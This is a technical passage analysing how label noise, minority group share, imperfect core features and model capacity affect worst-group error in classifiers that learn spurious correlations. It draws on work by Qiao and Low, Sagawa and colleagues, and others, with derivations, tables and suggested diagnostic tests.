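Adding capacity to a model raises R if each new nuisance feature varies as much as the old ones. In Qiao and Low's simulation and in the analysis by Sagawa and colleagues, R stays the same because the variance of each nuisance feature shrinks as their number grows. There is no simple way to calculate R or the handicap for a deep network trained on photographs, so a team can use the theorem to predict which way the break-even size moves, but not to work out how many photographs to buy.

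The assumption that memorised examples don't affect each other also holds only approximately. With 3,000 random nuisance features, two examples typically overlap by about 2% (1/√3,000), but these overlaps add up. When a classifier memorises 255 examples, their combined effect on another example's score is typically about 29% (√(255/3,000)) of the boost an example gets from being memorised itself. Qiao and Low's proof assumes far more nuisance features than training examples, but here there are only three times as many (3,000 against 1,000).

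### Classifiers that use both kinds of feature

Training may end at neither candidate, since a classifier that mixes the two kinds of feature can have a smaller norm than both. Qiao and Low aimed to find at least one flawed classifier with a smaller norm than the core classifier. Finding one is enough to show that training won't end at the core classifier, but it doesn't show how heavily the final classifier relies on the background or how often it misclassifies a duck in a forest.

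The 2020 theorem by Sagawa and colleagues bounds the test error because its proof covers every classifier that fits the training data. It guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a sufficiently overparameterised linear classifier. The conditions are strict: the core features must be much noisier than the spurious ones, there must be at least 100 minority examples, and at most 1 in 2,001 training examples can come from the minority. The last two conditions imply more than 200,000 training examples.

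In a simple case, a short calculation that goes beyond Qiao and Low's proof gives the smallest-norm classifier itself. Suppose there is one core feature, equal to the true label (+1 or −1), and one spurious feature, equal to the spurious attribute on the same scale. Suppose also that the nuisance features of different training examples don't overlap at all. Let t be the score that the core and spurious features together give a minority example, counted as positive on the side of its true label. An example whose features already give it a score of m towards its recorded label needs another 1−m from its nuisance features, which costs (1−m)²/R. If N_right minority examples have correct labels and N_wrong have wrong ones, the part of ‖w‖² that depends on t is

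t²/2 + [N_right(1−t)² + N_wrong(1+t)²]/R

Setting the derivative to zero gives

t = (N_right − N_wrong) / (N_right + N_wrong + R/2) = n(1−γ)(1−2η) / [n(1−γ) + R/2]

The numerator is the effective minority sample, so this quantity matters for the classifier that training reaches as well as for the two candidates in the theorem. In this case t is positive whenever η is below one half, so the features always favour the right answer for a minority example. The score rises towards 1−2η as more data with the same mix is added.

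However, the details that the classifier has memorised can easily outweigh a small positive score. Every new photograph slightly resembles some of the memorised ones, which shifts its score by a random amount. The variance of this shift is the sum of (1−m)² over all training examples, divided by the number of nuisance features. Every wrong label increases that sum, including those in the majority groups.

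The table uses R = 100, γ = 0.99 and 30,000 nuisance features, ten times as many as in the simulation, to keep the overlaps small.

| η | n | Effective minority sample | Minority score t | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.17 | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1,250 | 10 | 0.16 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.08 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.14 | 26% |

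The majority error is below 2% in every row, so noise that is equally common in all groups raises error almost entirely in the minority. Majority examples have much higher scores, so the same random contribution rarely changes the sign of their scores.

Restoring the effective minority sample to 10 barely lowers the minority error. At η = 0.25, the additional 1,000 examples raise the minority score from 0.08 to 0.14, but they also add 250 wrong labels for the model to memorise. The sizes 1,250, 2,000 and 5,000 restore the balance between the two norms in the theorem, but a team that used them to predict minority error would collect too little data.

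Results on photographs also suggest that the drop in the effective number of minority examples understates the damage. With 10% of labels flipped, the effective number of blond men in CelebA falls by a fifth, from 1,387 to about 1,110. Qiao and Low found that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, with the groups weighted equally, fell from 88.1% to 63.1%. Removing a fifth of the blond men from a clean dataset would be unlikely to lower accuracy that much.

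### The simulation

Qiao and Low tested their argument on artificial data. Each of the five core features is the true label (+1 or −1) plus random variation with variance 0.25, and each of the five spurious features is the spurious attribute plus random variation with the same variance. The other 3,000 features are pure noise. A classifier that averages the five core features would misclassify only about 4 examples in a million, so the assumption of perfect core features nearly holds.

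In earlier simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training failed the minority only when the spurious features were sufficiently informative compared with the core features. Qiao and Low made the two equally informative, so that any failure would have to come from the group shares and the label noise.

They trained a logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights (slight regularisation) and repeated each setting on fresh random data, 5 times according to the figure caption and 10 according to the appendix. In the first experiment, which produced the steeper rise in minority error, they kept n at 1,000 and γ at 0.99 and raised η from 0 to 0.25. In a version with one core and one spurious feature, the boundary between the classes tilted towards the spurious feature as the noise increased.

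The second experiment varied the size of the training set instead, and all the errors fell. Qiao and Low also repeated both experiments after randomly mixing all the features together, so that no single input was purely core or purely spurious, and got very similar results. The charts for the mixed version extend to about 40% error for noise rates up to 0.25 and cover training sets of 1,000 to 1 million examples.

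The range of training-set sizes limits how well the second experiment tests the theorem. A linear classifier with 3,010 weights can't memorise the wrong labels in a training set of a million, so for most of the range the improvement must have a different cause. The experiment supports collecting more data under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence that the harm from memorisation explains the improvement.

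Qiao and Low also trained the two candidate classifiers separately and compared their norms. The spurious classifier had the larger norm with clean labels, as the theorem predicts, but tended to have the smaller one as noise increased. This reversal doesn't follow from the theorem. In this simulation the core features should have almost no handicap, and the core classifier has fewer examples to memorise on average at any noise rate below one half, so noise should narrow the difference between the norms without reversing it.

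Chance may explain part of the reversal, since the two classifiers each memorise about 250 examples and an effective minority sample of 5 makes only a small difference between them. Regularisation may also contribute. It stops the weights from growing before both classifiers reach the same margin, so a classifier can have a small norm because it fits the labels less closely.

### Noise and the precision of an estimate

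Other fields measure effective sample size differently. When the aim is to estimate a quantity from noisy labels, such as the average difference between two classes, the usual discount factor is (1−2η)².

Suppose a feature x has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, with variance σ² in both. Code the classes as +1 and −1, and let ỹ be the recorded label. With correct labels, the average of ỹx over n examples estimates μ with variance σ²/n. With symmetric noise, a share η of the products have the wrong sign, so the average estimates

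(1−η)μ − ημ = (1−2η)μ

Dividing by 1−2η removes the bias but magnifies the random error by the same factor, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1−2η)². The variance of the corrected estimate is

[σ² + 4η(1−η)μ²] / [n(1−2η)²]

When μ is small compared with σ, this is close to σ²/[n(1−2η)²], so n noisy examples give about the same precision as n(1−2η)² clean ones. At η = 0.25, matching the precision of clean labels therefore takes four times the data, while restoring the effective minority sample takes twice the data. The first multiple is larger for a feature that separates the classes more clearly, and is seven when μ equals σ.

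The same square appears in a classic result about choosing between classifiers. Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that picking the classifier with the fewest mistakes on noisy training labels works if the training set is large enough, and Diochnos restates the proof. Suppose there are K candidates, one of which is perfect on the true labels. With probability at least 1−p, the chosen classifier has a true error below a if

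n ≥ 2 ln(2K/p) / [a²(1−2η)²]

Noise shrinks the difference between any two classifiers' error rates to 1−2η times its original size. The random error in a measured rate falls only as 1/√n, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times the data.

The bound is useful for showing how the required sample size depends on η, but it is far too conservative for deciding how many examples to collect. For a = 1%, p = 5% and two candidates, it gives about 88,000 examples as the noise rate approaches zero and 350,000 at η = 0.25. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a sharper bound, which grows with 1/a instead of 1/a².

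For the running example, a direct calculation is more informative. Suppose a team picks either the core or the spurious features, whichever make fewer mistakes on the recorded labels. Their predictions differ only on minority examples, so the core features make fewer mistakes if more than half of the minority labels are correct. The table gives the probability that half or fewer are correct.

| η | n = 1,000 | n multiplied by 1/(1−2η) | n multiplied by 1/(1−2η)² |
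|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.8% | 1.4% (n = 2,000) | 0.06% (n = 4,000) |
| 0.4 | 37% | 9.8% (n = 5,000) | 0.1% (n = 25,000) |

With clean labels, the probability that the core features fail to win is zero. Restoring the effective minority sample to 10 restores their average lead, but at η = 0.4 they still fail almost one time in ten. Reliability depends on the size of the lead relative to its random variation, and keeping that ratio steady as noise increases requires increasing the sample by a factor of roughly 1/(1−2η)². For a team that wants a dependable result, this is a better planning factor than 1/(1−2η), which is an optimistic minimum.

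van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, used a similar comparison to price data of different quality. They extend a method that replaces the loss on each noisy example with a corrected loss, whose average over the noise equals the loss on the true label. If a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one +1, the corrected loss under symmetric noise takes the values ±1/(1−2η). They suggest buying the type of data with the lowest price multiplied by the square of the largest corrected loss. Under that rule, a label with a 25% chance of being wrong is worth buying only if it costs less than a quarter of the price of a correct one.

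Their analysis also found that noise of this kind changes only the constant factor in the error bound, not the rate at which the bound shrinks as n grows. The rule comes from upper bounds on error and treats all examples as equally informative, so it doesn't account for the scarcity of minority examples.

### Kish's formula for weighted samples

Survey statisticians use a third measure, due to Leslie Kish, when some respondents count for more than others. If example i has weight wᵢ, the effective sample size is

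(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Giving the minority and the majority equal total weight in the running example means a weight of 1/10 for each minority example and 1/990 for each majority example. The formula then gives

(1 + 1)² / (1/10 + 1/990) = 39.6

With 10 minority and 990 majority examples, an average that weights both groups equally is about as precise as an unweighted average of 39.6 examples, if the variance is the same in both groups. This figure is larger than 10 because half of the average comes from the majority, whose many examples give a very precise estimate. It doesn't measure how well a classifier can learn the minority, which still has only 10 examples.

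| Measure | η = 0 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.4 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n(1−γ)(1−2η) | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | Extra examples the spurious classifier must memorise |
| n(1−2η)² | 1,000 | 640 | 250 | 40 | Clean examples that would estimate a class difference as precisely |
| Kish, true groups | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 | Precision of an average that counts both groups equally |
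| Kish, recorded labels | 39.6 | 385 | 760 | 962 | The same formula with mislabeled examples in the wrong group |

Kish's formula has no term for wrong labels, so its result is the same at every noise rate when computed from the true groups. Most teams would have to compute it from recorded labels, and the result then rises as the labels get worse. At η = 0.1, mislabeled majority examples increase the apparent minority group from 10 to 108. This makes the weights more even and raises the formula's result almost tenfold, to 385, even though the effective minority sample falls from 10 to 8.

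## When the gap remains with unlimited data

The effective minority sample grows in proportion to the training set, so more data with the same group mix should eventually favour the core features. This argument depends on three assumptions: core features always identify the true label, label noise is equally common in every group, and training finds the best classifier. If any of them fails, the gap may remain no matter how much data a team collects.

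As n grows, a model of fixed capacity can no longer memorise its training set. The best it can then do is predict the label that annotators recorded most often for each kind of input. This rule is the best training predictor. How it classifies a duck in a forest largely determines whether the gap can close.

### Where more data does work

Symmetric noise alone does no lasting harm. Suppose that η = 0.25 and that a bird's features always identify it. Three quarters of waterbird photographs then carry the label "waterbird", whatever the background. Qiao and Low worked out what this means for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Let f be the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. Correctly labeled examples push f up in proportion to (1−η)(1−f), and mislabeled ones push it down in proportion to ηf. The two balance at

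f = 1−η

Since η is below one half, f is above one half, and the classifier gets every photograph right, including those in the minority. Qiao and Low also proved that no classifier using only the background can make fewer errors on the recorded labels. Both proofs assume perfect core features and show that a good solution exists, but not that training will reach it.

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call core features "fully informative" if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Core features can meet this definition even when the labels have symmetric noise. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labeled by people meet it, except when objects are blurred and annotators may rely on the background.

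Even fully informative features guarantee success only on the known groups. In an example from the same paper, the core and spurious features each take the value 0 or 1. A classifier that gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.5 gets all four combinations right, so no amount of data from these groups would rule it out. It could still fail under a domain shift in which the spurious feature takes a more extreme value, such as −2.

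### Core features that are sometimes wrong

Let ε be the error, on correct labels, of the best classifier that uses core features alone. Qiao and Low assume that ε is zero. The following algebra extends their memorisation count to other values and is not in their paper. The core classifier must memorise an example if exactly one of two things has gone wrong: its features point to the wrong class, or the recorded label is wrong. If label flips are independent of the features' mistakes, the counts are

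core classifier: n[η + (1−2η)ε]

spurious classifier: n[η + (1−2η)(1−γ)]

difference: n(1−2η)(1−γ−ε)

More data makes the model rely more on the core features only if their error rate, ε, is smaller than the minority share, 1−γ. If ε is larger, more data makes the model rely more on the background. Symmetric label noise shrinks the difference in how accurately the core features and the background predict the label, but it can't change which is more accurate.

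| ε | Difference at n = 1,000, η = 0 | Difference at n = 1,000, η = 0.25 | Difference at n = 10,000, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | −20 | −10 | −100 |

With γ = 0.99, a core classifier that is 97% accurate does worse on the training mix than the background, which is 99% accurate. Even inside the limit, the break-even training set size grows by a factor of (1−γ)/(1−γ−ε), which is 2 at ε = 0.5% and 10 at ε = 0.9%.

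Qiao and Low argue that their analysis also covers imperfect core features because it allows for label noise. That holds only if the missing information affects the core classifier and the background classifier equally. Both must memorise a flipped label on a majority example. But when a photograph crops out the bird's bill, the background still predicts the label 99% of the time, so only the core classifier does worse. Qiao and Low acknowledge that core features may not separate the classes in practice, in which case their theorem may not apply directly.

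The count compares two extreme candidates, but the best training predictor can combine their evidence. If the core evidence is all-or-nothing, the predictor follows whichever source is more reliable, so the minority error jumps from ε to 100% as ε passes 1−γ. But most evidence is graded. Some birds, for example, are easy to identify, while others are ambiguous.

A simple model shows the effect of graded evidence. Suppose the core feature is a measurement z with variance 1 and a mean of +μ for waterbirds and −μ for landbirds, so that ε = Φ(−μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The measurement contributes 2μz to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of "waterbird". The background adds or subtracts L = ln(γ/(1−γ)), which is 4.6 at γ = 0.99. The best training predictor therefore demands stronger evidence from a minority bird, and its errors are

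minority error = Φ(−μ + L/(2μ))

majority error = Φ(−μ − L/(2μ))

| ε | Minority error | Majority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 3% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 70% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

These are errors with unlimited data, and symmetric noise doesn't change them because it never changes which true label is more probable. With graded evidence, some gap remains whenever ε is above zero, so the condition ε < 1−γ doesn't guarantee equal errors. At ε = 0.5%, for example, the count favours the core features, but the same formula gives a minority error of about 5%.

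The table also shows why ordinary training leaves the gap in place. At ε = 3%, using the background cuts the overall error from 3% to 0.35%, and the added errors are confined to 1% of the examples. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes a similar conflict in a model where the spurious feature is also a noisy measurement. The best linear classifier for the majority gives that feature a positive weight, and the best one for the minority gives it a negative weight of the same relative size, so no single set of weights is best for both.

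### When the spurious attribute follows the recorded label

So far the background has been linked to the true label, and the annotator's mistakes came afterwards. Colored MNIST reverses this order by basing each digit's colour on its already noisy label. Colour therefore carries information about the annotation errors that the digit's shape cannot provide.

Across the two training sources, colour agrees with the recorded label 85% of the time and digit shape 75% of the time. The log-odds for each are

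colour: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

digit shape: ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

Given the recorded label, colour and shape are independent, so their log-odds add. If both indicate the same class, the total is 2.83 and that class matches the recorded label 94% of the time. If they disagree, the total favours colour's class by 0.64, and that class matches the recorded label 65% of the time. The best predictor on the training data therefore always predicts the class colour indicates. It is wrong whenever colour and the recorded label disagree, which happens in 15% of the training data and 90% of the test data, so its test accuracy is 10%.

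Counting memorised images leads to the same conclusion. Out of 50,000 images, a classifier based on digit shape must memorise 12,500, while one based on colour must memorise only 7,500. Doubling the dataset would double this difference from 5,000 to 10,000. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data. This is slightly more than the 85% achievable from colour alone, which suggests that the network also memorised some exceptions. Its test accuracy was 17.1%, close to but above the 10% limit.

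Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, measured how more data affects ordinary training on several versions of this dataset. In one version, they left the digit labels clean and selected images so that colour usually matched the label. In another, they flipped a quarter of the labels and tied colour to whether a label was flipped, so digits of one colour were probably mislabelled. They reversed the colour pattern in every test set.

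| Training images | Test error, colour follows recorded label | Test error, colour follows clean label | Test error, colour follows the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 47.3% | 65.2% |
| 5,000 | 75.2% | 23.9% | 67.9% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 15.8% | 66.9% |
| 30,000 | 69.9% | 9.9% | 67.3% |
| 60,000 | 72.0% | 8.2% | 67.6% |

Sixty times as much data removed most of the error when the labels were clean, but hardly any when colour followed the noisy labels. This is the most direct evidence that how the labels are generated can matter more than the size of the dataset. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the clean version has no label noise and also ties colour to the true digit. A version with noisy labels and colour tied to the true digit would isolate the effect of the order in which colour and label noise are added.

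The theory would suggest that the test error rises towards 90%, the error of the best training predictor, but the first column doesn't show this. Ahuja and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data, long enough for a network to memorise many images, which may have weakened its reliance on colour. For regression, they proved that ordinary training keeps using a spurious feature even with infinite data if the feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with the label's noise. The lasting error can still be small, as it was in one of their regression experiments.

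If colour follows the recorded label, noise can change which feature better predicts that label. When colour matches the recorded label 85% of the time, digit shape is the better predictor only if η is below 0.15. Qiao and Low varied the noise on Colored MNIST, and the test accuracy of ordinary training fell from 97.1% with no noise to 77.8% at η = 0.1 and 39.5% at η = 0.25. If they coloured the digits after flipping the labels, as in the original design, the last two results fall on either side of that threshold. They selected models using examples from the test distribution, which may explain why 39.5% is so much higher than 17.1%.

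Colour agrees with the true digit on 67.5% of these images, and only 5.6% of those have wrong labels. Among the other 32.5%, which are the minority in this report's sense, 65.4% of the labels are wrong. When an attribute follows the recorded label, label noise is therefore concentrated in the minority groups.

### Noise concentrated in the minority

Annotators can produce the same pattern unintentionally. Suppose they guess from the background whenever a bird is hard to see. Their guesses are right for majority birds and wrong for minority birds, so nearly all the errors fall in the minority groups. Jo and colleagues call this subgroup-concentrated label noise.

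Let η_min and η_maj be the flip rates in the minority and the majority. With perfect core features, extending the count to separate rates gives

core classifier: n[γη_maj + (1−γ)η_min]

spurious classifier: n[γη_maj + (1−γ)(1−η_min)]

difference: n(1−γ)(1−2η_min)

The majority's noise cancels, so it doesn't affect which features have the advantage.

At η_min = 0.6, the running example has four correctly labeled minority examples and six mislabeled ones, a difference of −2. The difference becomes −20 with 10,000 examples and −200 with 100,000, so collecting more data increases the surplus of mislabeled examples. With unlimited data, 60% of waterbirds on land are labeled "landbird", so the best training predictor classifies all of them as landbirds. At η_min = 0.4, it would classify them all correctly. Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the overall noise rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which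 a routine audit of label quality would probably miss.

Pooling the minority groups can hide a flip rate above one half in one of them. Suppose that 60% of the labels were wrong among the 56 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, and that all 184 landbirds on water were labeled correctly. The effective counts would be −11 and 184, for a total of 173. Although the total is positive, a flexible model with unlimited data of this kind would still learn to call waterbirds on land "landbirds". The flip rate has to be below one half in each minority group separately.

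Imperfect core features and concentrated noise also make each other worse. If the core classifier has the same error ε in every group, the difference becomes

n[(1−γ)(1−2η_min)(1−ε) − γ(1−2η_maj)ε]

When the majority labels are clean and a quarter of the minority labels are wrong, the largest tolerable ε falls from 1% to about 0.5%. A team could pass separate tests for core accuracy and minority labels and still fail the combined condition.

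### A network that learns the shortcut first

Even when labels are clean and the core features predict them perfectly, training may not find those features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a problem of this kind. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label, so a network has to combine them. The third value is a spurious attribute that agrees with the label with probability γ, and the rest are random.

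They trained a network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Every batch was new, so the network had no opportunity to memorise. Their theorem covers a training run whose number of steps is roughly log d divided by the step size. By the end of it, with high probability,

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

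where C is a large constant. As d grows, the first tends to 100% and the second to zero. The main assumptions are:

- the minority share 1−γ is much smaller than 1/log d, so it vanishes as d grows;
- the weights start at a small random scale θ, and the step size is small;
- the hidden layer has more than about log⁵d units, but no more than a power of d;
- each batch has many more than d(log d)⁶/θ² examples.

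The network relies on the spurious attribute because it learns that attribute first. The attribute is a single value that produces a consistent gradient from the first steps, so the weight on it grows exponentially. The gradient for the XOR features starts out smaller by a factor of about √d. Once the network classifies the majority examples confidently, they contribute little loss, and the gradient for learning XOR shrinks exponentially. The minority examples are too rare to reverse this during training.

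Without the spurious attribute, XOR can be learned from a number of examples proportional to d times a power of log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network can train on far more and still fail. If θ = 1/d, for instance, a single batch must contain more than d³ examples. This comparison makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because larger batches make each step more accurate without adding steps, and because a smaller starting scale also slows the learning of XOR, as LaBonte and Muthukumar point out.

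The theorem also does not establish that the failure is permanent. It describes the network at a particular stopping time and assumes that the minority share shrinks as the problem grows, whereas collecting more data with the same mix keeps that share constant. In simulations with d = 100 and batches of 5,000, some hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps when the minority share was large enough. Separate units retained the spurious feature, but the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

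For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised network with one hidden unit. Once the spurious weight has levelled off, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

2γ(1−γ) ln(γ/(1−γ))

and overtakes the spurious weight after a time inversely proportional to that rate. Putting in a starting XOR weight of 0.01 and the step size from the simulations, 0.05, gives about 250 steps for a minority share of 10%, 1,200 for 1% and 8,100 for 0.1%. At 5,000 new examples per step, the last figure means 40 million examples. The formula ignores interactions between units, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a small fixed minority share delays the core features without ruling them out.

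### A test for each condition

When core features are imperfect, the relevant comparison is between ε and the minority share. One way to estimate ε is to mask the backgrounds, have experts classify the birds, and check their answers against labels known to be correct. At γ = 0.99 this takes at least 300 photographs, since even a perfect score on 300 shows only that the error is probably below 1%. The estimate is based on what people can see, and a network may extract less information from the same photographs.

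If the background is uninformative when the groups are equally common, a classifier's worst-group error on correct labels is also an upper limit on ε. Qiao and Low's best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without added noise was 88.0%, so ε is at most about 12% there. The minority share is 5%, which is below that limit, so this result doesn't settle whether the condition holds.

One can test whether the spurious attribute follows the recorded label by comparing label error rates on the two backgrounds, using photographs of birds whose true class an expert has confirmed. Similar rates within each class mean that the background followed the true label. In Colored MNIST, where color follows the recorded label, the equivalent rates are 5.6% and 65.4%. The source of the labels also matters. *Invariant Risk Minimization* distinguishes annotations made by looking at an image from labels obtained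 elsewhere, such as a biopsy result attached to an X-ray. In the second case, something in the image may be a consequence of the label, so the comparison needs more care.

For concentrated noise, the flip rate should be estimated in each true minority group, because checking only the apparent minority group would be misleading. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples truly belong to the minority, η_min = 0.6, and the majority labels are clean. The apparent minority group then contains only the four correctly labeled examples, so it appears to have no label errors. The six mislabeled examples are among the other 996, where a random check of 200 would find about one. It is better to have an expert look for waterbirds in land photographs labeled "landbird" and for landbirds in water photographs labeled "waterbird". The sample also has to be large enough. If 4 of 10 labels are wrong, the true rate could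 be from about 12% to 74%, while 40 wrong out of 100 narrows the range to roughly 30% to 50%.

If the data pass these tests and the minority error is still high, the next step is to train the same network on a subset with balanced backgrounds. Success there shows that the network can learn the core features. The step after that is a separate, longer run on the original mix, with several times as many training steps and new examples where possible. If a plot of the minority error on held-out data shows a late fall during this run, like the one in the XOR simulations, the earlier runs stopped too soon.

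## Whether the model memorises its training labels

Training for longer gives a network time to learn core features, but also to memorise wrong labels. A model that can fit every training label may correctly classify its few training photographs of ducks in forests by memorising details peculiar to each one, and still fail on new photographs of ducks in forests. A model too small to do this can lower its loss on those training photographs only by using features the ducks share with other birds. Adding the same photographs can therefore affect the two models differently.

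### Larger models trained with reweighting

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues measured how model size affects worst-group error. They trained with reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that every group counts equally. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ten-layer image network from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they trained a logistic regression on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of a fixed pretrained network's outputs for each photograph. They also simulated 3,000 examples, 10% of them from minority groups, with core features far noisier than the spurious ones.

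| Data | Lowest worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of models that fit every label |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 combinations) | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

The best model in each row was too small to fit its training set. It misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. The large models made no training errors but did worst on new examples from the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land. They had lower average error than the small models, so a team that checked only the average would have chosen the wrong size.

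The simulation links the harm to the spurious features. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced those features with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also did best when all groups were equally common.

The rise in worst-group error with model size is largely because reweighting helps only the small models. Once a model can fit every label, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the max-margin classifier regardless of how the examples are weighted, so reweighting changes the result only while some examples remain unfitted. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds.

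### Two norms that grow with the training set

The first part of Theorem 1 by Sagawa and colleagues is the earlier result that worst-group error is at least two thirds. The second part covers a reweighted classifier that has no nuisance features it could use to memorise labels. Its worst-group error is below one quarter when 1 in 2,001 training examples is from the minority group and both groups grow without limit.

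The first part rests on two bounds on the norm. Let R be the sum of an example's squared nuisance features, as before, and let a, b and c be positive constants. Then, with high probability,

some spurious classifier has ‖w_spu‖² ≤ a + b·n(1−γ)/R

every core classifier has ‖w_core‖² ≥ c·n/R

The spurious classifier memorises only the minority examples, which make up at most 0.05% of the data. The core classifier must memorise a constant fraction ε of all n examples because the core feature is noisy. That feature has a mean of ±1 and a variance of at least 1, so ε is at least 16%.

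At fixed group shares, doubling n doubles both of the terms that depend on it. The difference between the squared norms is at least

[c − b(1−γ)]·n/R − a

When the minority share is small enough to make the bracket positive, this difference grows with n, so collecting more data with the same group mix strengthens the preference for the background. Only a change in the group shares or in the features could reverse that preference.

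Qiao and Low reach the opposite conclusion about more data because they assume perfect core features, which put ε below the minority share.

### Larger models trained without reweighting

Most teams don't know the groups in their training data, so they can't reweight by group. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They used ordinary training on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, some with random starting weights and others pretrained, and trained them until they fitted nearly all the training labels.

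Larger models did not increase worst-group error in any of these settings. For networks trained from random weights, the error stayed about the same as size increased. For pretrained networks, it fell steadily on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and barely changed on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers.

These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues. First, without reweighting, small models have no benefit from it to lose as they grow. Second, the Waterbirds experiments enlarged different parts of the model. Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and added random combinations of its outputs, which increase the capacity to memorise without adding information about the bird. Pham and colleagues replaced the whole pretrained network with a larger one, which may also have supplied better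 core features. When Pham and colleagues repeated Sagawa and colleagues' design without reweighting, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell as the model grew, then levelled off near 50%.

"No harm" is a modest result when the error is already that high. Pham and colleagues found that Group DRO generally did better than ordinary training, and they recommend it where group labels exist. Neither team varied the size of the training set while keeping group shares fixed, so their results show how model capacity matters but not how many photographs would offset its effect.

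### When the training set outgrows the model

Adding data to a model of fixed size supplies more minority examples and eventually makes memorising every label impossible. Qiao and Low kept the number of features at 3,010 while raising n, so their simulation mixes the two effects.

A theorem by Thomas Cover shows where the change happens for a linear classifier. Suppose n points in p dimensions carry labels chosen by coin toss. If no special alignment exists among the points, the probability that a linear classifier without a constant term can fit all the labels is

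2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p−1)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. This is the chance of at most p−1 heads in n−1 tosses, and it equals one half at n = 2p. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes the change as a step when the number of dimensions is large. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) puts the same threshold at p/n = 1/2. With 3,010 dimensions, the probability is 99.8% at n = 5,800, 50% at 6,020 and 1% at 6,200.

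Recorded labels are easier to fit than coin tosses, because the core features predict most of them. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a condition for partly noisy labels. In the notation used here, a linear classifier can fit them all, with probability tending to 1 as n and p grow, if n stays below p/(1−η). This is a guarantee, and the actual limit is higher. For Gaussian nuisance features and one perfect core feature, a geometric extension of Cover's argument puts the limit near

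n = p / min over t of [(1−2η)G(t) + η(1+t²)]

with G(t) = (1+t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t). Here t is the weight on the core feature relative to the nuisance weights, and φ is the normal density. At η = 0.5 the formula gives 2p, as Cover's theorem does, and with clean labels the limit disappears.

| η | Fit guaranteed up to about | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,300 | 12,000 |
| 0.25 | 4,000 | 7,200 |
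| 0.4 | 5,000 | 6,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The simulation with mixed features ran from 1,000 to 1 million examples. At these noise rates, the model could memorise every training label only up to roughly 10,000 examples. Beyond that limit, the effect of wrong labels fades gradually. For comparison, a least-squares regression with p weights and n examples fits a share p/n of the noise variance. With 3,010 weights, that share is 10% at 30,000 examples and 0.3% at 1 million.

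A cleaner experiment would increase the number of nuisance features in proportion to n, so that the model could always memorise all its training labels. The smallest-norm calculation used earlier for a perfect core feature predicts the outcome. The table keeps γ = 0.99, η = 0.25 and R = 100, with 30 nuisance features per training example.

| n | Nuisance features | Minority score t | Minority error |
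|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 0.08 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 60,000 | 0.14 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.33 | 2% |

In this model, more data helps even though the classifier still memorises every wrong label. With the number of nuisance features fixed at 30,000, the error at n = 2,000 was 26% instead of 18%, because the memorised details overlapped more. Additional data can therefore help least as the dataset approaches the limit of what the classifier can memorise, and minority error might rise there before it falls.

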